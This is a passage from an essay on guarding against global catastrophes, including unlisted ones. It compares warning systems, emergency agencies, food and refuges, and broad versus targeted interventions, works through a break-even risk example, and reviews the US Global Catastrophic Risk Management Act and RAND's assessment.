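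It also produces false alarms. Yudkowsky gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs, but to prevent the disaster NASA would have had to act on every sign that looked equally serious at the time. If a panel flagged 200 possible hazards and investigating each cost $5 million, the total would be $1 billion. That would be cheap if even one of the hazards could have killed everyone, but an official who had paid for 199 false alarms might not keep the programme going.

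Other warning systems are meant to detect a disaster that has already begun. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" pandemic, in which a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before people fall ill. If the number of infections doubled every five days and symptoms took 100 days to appear, about a million people would be carrying the pathogen when the first patient fell ill. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage, including that of viruses nobody has described. If they noticed the pathogen when 1,000 people carried it, the warning would come on day 50. Somebody would still have to recognise that a virus was dangerous before it had made anyone ill.

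### Agencies that can respond to anything

An agency that can bring food, generators and medical teams to a disaster area doesn't need to know in advance what the disaster will be. The main American example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, FEMA helped in 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters in 2023. In 2022 and 2023 it also deployed 11 times to incidents outside the Stafford Act, the country's main disaster law.

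That flexibility depends on having enough staff. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, has reported problems with FEMA's workforce for more than a decade and put it on a list of high-risk government activities in February 2025. More employees left through voluntary departure programmes over the following year. FEMA also relies on help from unharmed regions, and a global catastrophe might leave none.

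The measures protect different layers of humanity's defences and fail in different ways:

| Measure | Layer it strengthens | Where it helps most | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food without sunlight | Final survival | Nuclear winter, eruptions, asteroids, crop disease | A hostile AI, or a pathogen that kills people directly |
| Refuges | Final survival | Engineered pandemics, famine with fighting | A hostile AI, or a pathogen that gets in before the doors close |
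| Horizon scanning | Prevention | New technologies | Secret work and accidental discoveries |
| Disease surveillance | Response | Pandemics that start slowly | A pathogen already everywhere |
| Emergency agencies | Response | Disasters that spare some regions | A disaster that strikes everywhere at once |

A hostile AI is the hardest case for this kind of protection because, unlike an asteroid, it could look for the refuges and sabotage the food supply. Horizon scanning might help, but only before people lost control of the AI.

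### Broad and targeted work

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead contrasts broad and targeted ways of improving the distant future. Targeted work aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid. Broad work, such as improving education, relies on many benefits that nobody can predict in detail.

Broad interventions overlap with general-purpose protection but aren't the same. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes how many ways a measure could help from how many steps it takes to help. Peace could reduce risk in many ways, each involving many steps. A food stockpile could also help in many disasters, but in few steps, because people can eat the food directly.

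To argue for broad work, Beckstead imagines a reader in 1500 who comes across a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate that well. Sketching telephones would be useless because the reader knows nothing about electricity. Becoming a teacher or defending science would do more good. The writer Gwern Branwen applies the point to extinction with the example of someone in England in 1500 who wanted to prevent the end of the world and might have spent a lifetime studying the Devil.

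Ord replies that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading because most of today's risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, which people can now work on directly. This is a good answer for AI and engineered viruses, but someone worried about an unlisted invention is in much the same position as the reader in 1500.

Ord also argues that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar achieves very little in a field that large. This is a strong objection to funding schools with money meant for preventing extinction, but a much weaker one to working on ways to produce food without sunlight, which hardly anyone funds.

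The benefits of broad work are also hard to estimate. Beckstead roughly calculated that speeding up progress by one year would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, because humanity would spend less time exposed to nuclear war. But he accepted that someone else might calculate that faster progress raises the risk, and he concluded that nobody knows how broad the best measures are.

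Targeted measures are often easier to test. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which showed that a collision can change an asteroid's path. Engineers can test a food factory or a bunker too, but not against a hazard they haven't identified. However, *Can we know what to do about AI?* raises the worry that highly targeted action on distant events might have no lasting effect, miss its mark or backfire.

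The case for targeted work is strongest if a few hazards account for most of the risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) published the view that, for every hazard except possibly advanced AI, extinction is much less likely than a smaller global catastrophe. If that is right, AI could account for most of the extinction risk, and most general-purpose protection would not reduce it. General measures would look better to someone who also wanted to prevent the smaller catastrophes.

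### A break-even example

Suppose the total risk is 10%, and half of it comes from AI. For the same money, a planner can buy either a general measure that cuts every risk by 2% or a targeted one that cuts the AI risk by 5%. The general measure removes 0.2 percentage points from the total risk, and the targeted one removes 0.25. They would be equally good value if AI made up 40% of the total, or if the general measure either cut every risk by 2.5% or cost a fifth less.

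The comparison changes if the planner's 10% left out some causes, or if the general measure doesn't work against AI:

| Situation | General measure removes | Targeted measure removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20 points | 0.25 points |
| Another 5 points of unlisted risk | 0.30 points | 0.25 points |
| General measure fails against AI | 0.10 points | 0.25 points |
| Both changes | 0.20 points | 0.25 points |

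If the general measure works against every hazard, the two are equal when unlisted risk is 2.5 points. If it fails against AI, unlisted risk has to be 7.5 points, and the measure has to work as well against unlisted hazards as against the listed ones other than AI.

Uncertainty about which hazard is largest also favours the general measure. If there is a 70% chance that AI accounts for half of the 10% total risk and a 30% chance that it accounts for only a tenth, the targeted measure removes 0.19 percentage points on average, slightly less than the general measure's 0.2.

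On Ord's figures, cutting the AI risk by 5% removes half a percentage point from the total risk. A general measure that did nothing against AI would have to cut every other risk, including the risk from unforeseen technologies, by 5.6% to achieve the same reduction. On the superforecasters' figures, where AI makes up a smaller share of the total, a cut of about 3% would be enough. A planner who takes Ord's view of AI should therefore require more of general measures before funding them.

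### How governments handle incomplete lists

In December 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the bill's purpose was to determine the "full range" of risks that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation. The law (U.S. Code, 2022) requires a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years and a "comprehensive list" of threats, including very unlikely ones.

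A list can't be comprehensive if some threats are unknown, and the first assessment, which RAND researchers carried out for the Department of Homeland Security, was narrower still. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. These six hazards are close to the examples in the law, except that the law also mentions "emerging technologies" in general. Of those technologies, the assessment covered AI and, under pandemics, synthetic biology, and it had no category for other threats.

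The team thought the evidence was good enough to call catastrophe very unlikely for only two of the hazards, asteroids or comets and supervolcanoes. For the other four, they judged the uncertainty too deep for a reliable assessment. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, for example, ranged from negligible to more than 80%. A cumulative estimate built on such figures would be no more reliable than the figures themselves.

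Willis and colleagues found that hazards share some causes and remedies. Technological change, weak international coordination, stalled human development and interactions between hazards all affect the total risk. The recovery options they list include food stockpiles after a nuclear war and replacement resources after a supereruption. For AI, they marked recovery as "not applicable" because the possible outcomes were too uncertain.

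They recommend planning for a hazard once there is adequate evidence about it, but there can never be adequate evidence about a hazard nobody has listed. However, they also recommend adapting plans to uncertainty that research can't remove, and warn of risks "lurking in the shadows of society's collective ignorance".

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, UNDRR, used a literature review and a survey to study hazards that could grow into global or existential catastrophes. This method can draw attention to familiar dangers that people have underestimated, but experts can't name a hazard that none of them has imagined.

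The American law's response plan deals with unknown causes better than its list does. The law requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after any "catastrophic incident", which it defines by effects such as mass casualties, evacuations and severe disruption. The strategy must cover the supply of essential goods, help from allied countries and the extended loss of several levels of critical infrastructure. Planners can prepare for all of this without knowing the cause of the disaster. But the strategy is for civilians in the United States, and it depends on a surviving government to carry it out.
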